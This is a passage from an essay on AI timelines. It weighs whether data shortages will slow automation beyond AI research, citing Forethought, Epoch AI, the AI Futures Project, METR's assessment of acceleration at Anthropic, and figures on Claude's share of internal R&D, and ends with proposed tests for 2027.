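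Forethought doubts that privacy law is a strong barrier. Companies already let cloud providers handle sensitive data under standard contracts, they can retrain a model on their own computers, and AI should become better at removing protected details. It still expects real delays in heavily regulated industries. A hospital that records its doctors also records its patients, and an unusual medical history can identify a patient even after the name is removed.

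Workers' resistance may matter more, because useful recordings depend on their cooperation. Meta can insist on tracking its employees, who won only the right to pause the tracker for half an hour. Surgeons and unionised civil servants have more power to refuse. Workers who expect the recordings to be used to replace them could also keep their best methods off camera.

Rare skills are a different problem, because if only one person does a job, nobody can hire 1,000 people who do it. A model that shadowed that person might have only a year of experience to learn from. This could delay the automation of some important work, but it has little effect on when AI can do most cognitive work, since few people hold such jobs.

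But competition pushes companies to adopt AI quickly. When one insurance company cuts its costs with AI, its rivals soon have to follow. Forethought therefore guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion. It makes no such forecast for schools, courts or tax offices, which have no competitors.

### What the forecasters measure

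Forecasters have mostly considered only the quantity of data or have not separated data from a broader trend. In a 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOPs would be feasible by then. It found that electricity and chips would probably limit training more than data would, partly because images and video could supplement text, though its estimate for data was the most uncertain.

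Compute has kept pace with that forecast so far. If it grows fivefold a year, a laboratory would reach the target of 400 times Grok 4's compute in spring 2029. Data has changed more than the study's question allowed for, because laboratories have turned to synthetic text and RL tasks while published text collections have grown slowly. Whether there is enough data for a training run of a given size was a good question in 2024, but we can't tell from the answer which jobs the resulting model could do.

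The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its August 2026 forecast on trends in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). These trends reflect any data shortage that has already slowed progress, but not one that appears only when AI moves from programming into other fields.

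In November the group sharply shortened its forecast, mainly because of an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model.

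That is close to the start of Forethought's second phase. Once AI alone can do as much research as people, Forethought expects the two together to provide about ten times as much research labour. If software progress depends half on labour and half on compute, it would be about 3 times as fast (10^0.5), and overall AI progress would be about twice as fast. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that if METR is right, data has not prevented AI from taking over a large part of AI research.

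Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that faster growth in the compute available for experiments may explain about as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does. He notes that OpenAI's researchers would typically give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep frontier AI, which by his calculation means AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

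Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate appeared alongside Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that laboratories should publish regularly. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude studied how staff did them, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated each kind of task. "Led" means roughly that AI did most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

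The rise is striking even if the ratings are generous. But it doesn't show whether DePue or Forethought is right, because both would expect AI research to be automated early. A laboratory has its own code, chat logs and experiment records, can watch its researchers work, and can train on all of this without anyone else's permission. Tadepalli similarly argues that the METR assessment concerns the automation of AI research and offers no evidence on whether AI can collect the data it needs for everything else.

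### What to look for in 2027

The AI Futures Project has made the clearest predictions. All the forecasters in its November update expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their methods give central dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That would mean automated research had quickly overcome any shortage of data in other fields.

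The group's forecasting record is mixed. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, it predicted how AI would develop over the next few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. In November, they estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027. Tadepalli thinks 2027 is unlikely.

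Neither DePue nor Forethought makes dated predictions for 2027, but their arguments imply different results. The Forethought column assumes that AI research becomes largely automated that year. If it doesn't, Forethought's argument implies little about how 2027 will differ from 2026.

| What to check in 2027 | If DePue is right | If Forethought is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fields in which laboratories collected no new data | Models improve little | Models begin to improve quickly |
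| Examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar procedure | About as many as in 2026 | Far fewer by the end of the year |
| Accounting and law | Improve in step with new tasks and records | Can improve before laboratories collect much more data |
| Spending on outside data | Keeps rising quickly | May rise at first, then matters less |

Claude's share of AI research is a poor test because it could rise whichever view is right. Two measurements six months apart also allow very different forecasts. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August 2026 reaches 51% in February 2027 and 76% in August 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches about 92% by February 2027.

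A better test would measure how quickly models learn. An outside group could invent a bookkeeping system with its own rules, keep it off the internet, and give each new model 10, 100 and then 1,000 worked cases before testing it on new ones. If the models released in late 2027 still need 1,000 cases to do what a trainee can do after 10, laboratories will have to keep collecting data job by job. If the models need only 10, laboratories will still need access to each workplace, but much less of its data.
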